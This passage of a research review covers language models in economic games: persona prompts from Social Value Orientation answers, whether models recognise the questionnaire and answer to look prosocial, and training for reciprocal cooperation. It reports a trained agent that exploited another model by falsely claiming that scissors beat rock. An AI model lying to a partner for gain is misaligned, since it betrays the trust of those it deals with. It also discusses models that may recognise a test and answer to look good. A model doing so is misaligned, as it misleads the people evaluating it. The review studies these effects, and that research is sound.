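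The models' default behaviour varied widely. GPT-5.1 always passed when the game ended in an equal split, whereas GPT-5.4 ended the game from the third step onwards. Most models played almost the same way whether the last step led to an equal split or to nothing, although people played very differently in the two cases.

Assigned orientations did affect play. Saponara and colleagues took 56 sets of slider answers from the human experiment and put each one into the prompt, along with its score and category. Models given higher scores were less likely to end the game at almost every step. The exception was the last step of the version in which a final pass leaves both players with zero. Ending the game there is the prosocial choice, and higher scores made it slightly more likely.

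To compare the models with people, Saponara and colleagues weighted the 56 profiles by how common they were in the human sample. Using the profiles reduced the average error in predicting people's choices by 36% in the version with the equal split and by 25% in the version that ends with nothing. But a program that chose at random at every step came closer to human behaviour than three of the eight models in the version with the equal split, and closer than six in the version that ends with nothing.

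A close match with people doesn't show that a model understood the game, either. GPT-5.4-Mini had the best fit in the version with the equal split, but it was one of three models that passed the experiment's comprehension test less than 23% of the time.

### Recognising the questionnaire

The slider items, their scoring and their interpretation have been public since 2011, so language models have probably seen them in training. A model may therefore recognise the questionnaire and give the answers it associates with a good result. The review of psychometric tests offers some indirect support, since models with more extensive alignment training generally score higher on socially desirable traits. But such training could also make a model's choices more prosocial whether or not it recognises a test.

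The order effects count against the simplest version of this objection, because a model that had memorised the "right" division of points should pick it wherever it appears in the list. GPT-5.4 also gave self-interested answers when asked for its own choice, which would be odd if it had recognised the test and was trying to look prosocial. Neither result rules out recognition, because a model could recognise the items and still answer inconsistently.

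A direct test would replace the published amounts with new ones that involve the same trade-offs, and perhaps present them as something other than points. If scores changed a lot, familiarity with the original items would be a likely cause. Both Zhang and colleagues and Saponara and colleagues used the published amounts.

Recognition could also explain why personas work, since a model may know from the psychology literature that prosocial people cooperate more and play the Centipede Game accordingly. In Saponara and colleagues' experiment, the prompt that asked for a prediction named the SVO task, while the prompt that addressed the model as a participant did not. The two were similarly effective, so the models did not need the name. But both prompts stated the orientation's category, so the models could have relied on that label and ignored the six answers. Knowing how prosocial people behave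 is useful for simulating human behaviour, but the possibility that models rely on this knowledge makes the results poor evidence about their own preferences.

### Training on the other player's reward

Training can lead a language model to cooperate without a persona. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) trained language models in three two-player games. They removed the Prisoner's Dilemma's name and called its moves A and B to make it harder for the models to rely on pretraining data about the game.

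In the main new game, Trust-and-Split, two players divide ten coins in each of several rounds. Every coin is worth 10 to one player and 1 to the other, depending on their private rock-paper-scissors hands. The players exchange messages and then state how many coins they want. If they ask for more than ten in total, they receive coins in proportion to their requests. Both do best in the long run if they tell the truth and let whoever values the coins more take all of them.

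The table shows average rewards per round over eight training runs of a small Qwen model. Agents trained on the summed reward gave both players equal weight (w = 0.5). Advantage Alignment is a method that teaches agents to reciprocate.

| First agent trained with | Second agent trained with | First agent's reward | Second agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own reward | Own reward | 27.5 | 27.5 |
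| Summed reward | Summed reward | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Summed reward | Own reward | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Own reward | 26.2 | 30.0 |
| Advantage Alignment | Summed reward | 44.9 | 37.1 |

Selfish agents, trained on their own reward, told the truth about their hands but asked for every coin. Prosocial agents, trained on the summed reward, cooperated almost perfectly with each other, but selfish agents exploited them. As in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a mixed pair earned more in total than two selfish agents (68.1 against 55), but the prosocial agent earned 10 less than a selfish agent would have in its place.

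Advantage Alignment changes the weight an agent gives its partner's outcomes during a game. An advantage is how much better or worse an action turns out than expected. The method multiplies the partner's advantage by a weight based on the agent's own recent advantages, then adds the result to the agent's advantage. The weight is positive if the agent has been doing better than expected and negative if it has been doing worse. Agents therefore learn to help partners that treat them well and stop helping those that don't.

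This gave good protection against selfish agents, but training was unreliable. Two of the eight runs produced greedy agents, and all three attempts with a different model, Olmo3 7B, ended in malformed text. The method also requires the partner's rewards, but only during training.

Piche and colleagues also tried prompting a model to reciprocate. The prompted model played something like tit-for-tat in the disguised Prisoner's Dilemma, but in the two games about dividing items it cooperated less robustly than the trained agents. A cooperative model without such training can be easy to exploit. A small agent trained on its own reward against GPT-OSS-120B, which was set to use little reasoning, learned to take most of the reward, sometimes by falsely claiming that scissors beat rock. An agent trained the same way against an Advantage Alignment agent learned to cooperate.

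A designer can also train a model to imitate the choices of an agent with certain preferences. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) calculates the best choices for a selfish agent and for the *homo moralis* type described earlier in a Prisoner's Dilemma where one player moves first. It then trains a separate version of GPT-4o on each set of choices. Unlike assigning a persona, this training changes the model's weights, but the model learns from examples of the best choices rather than from rewards for its own choices.

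*Pedagogical Games* tested whether the effects of training on games carry over to other situations. A language model was trained with explicit moral rewards on games that consisted only of numbers, and it then took up to 35% fewer harmful actions in unrelated settings. The improvement appeared only after training on repeated public goods games that were suitably complex for the model. Two-player reciprocity games did not produce it.
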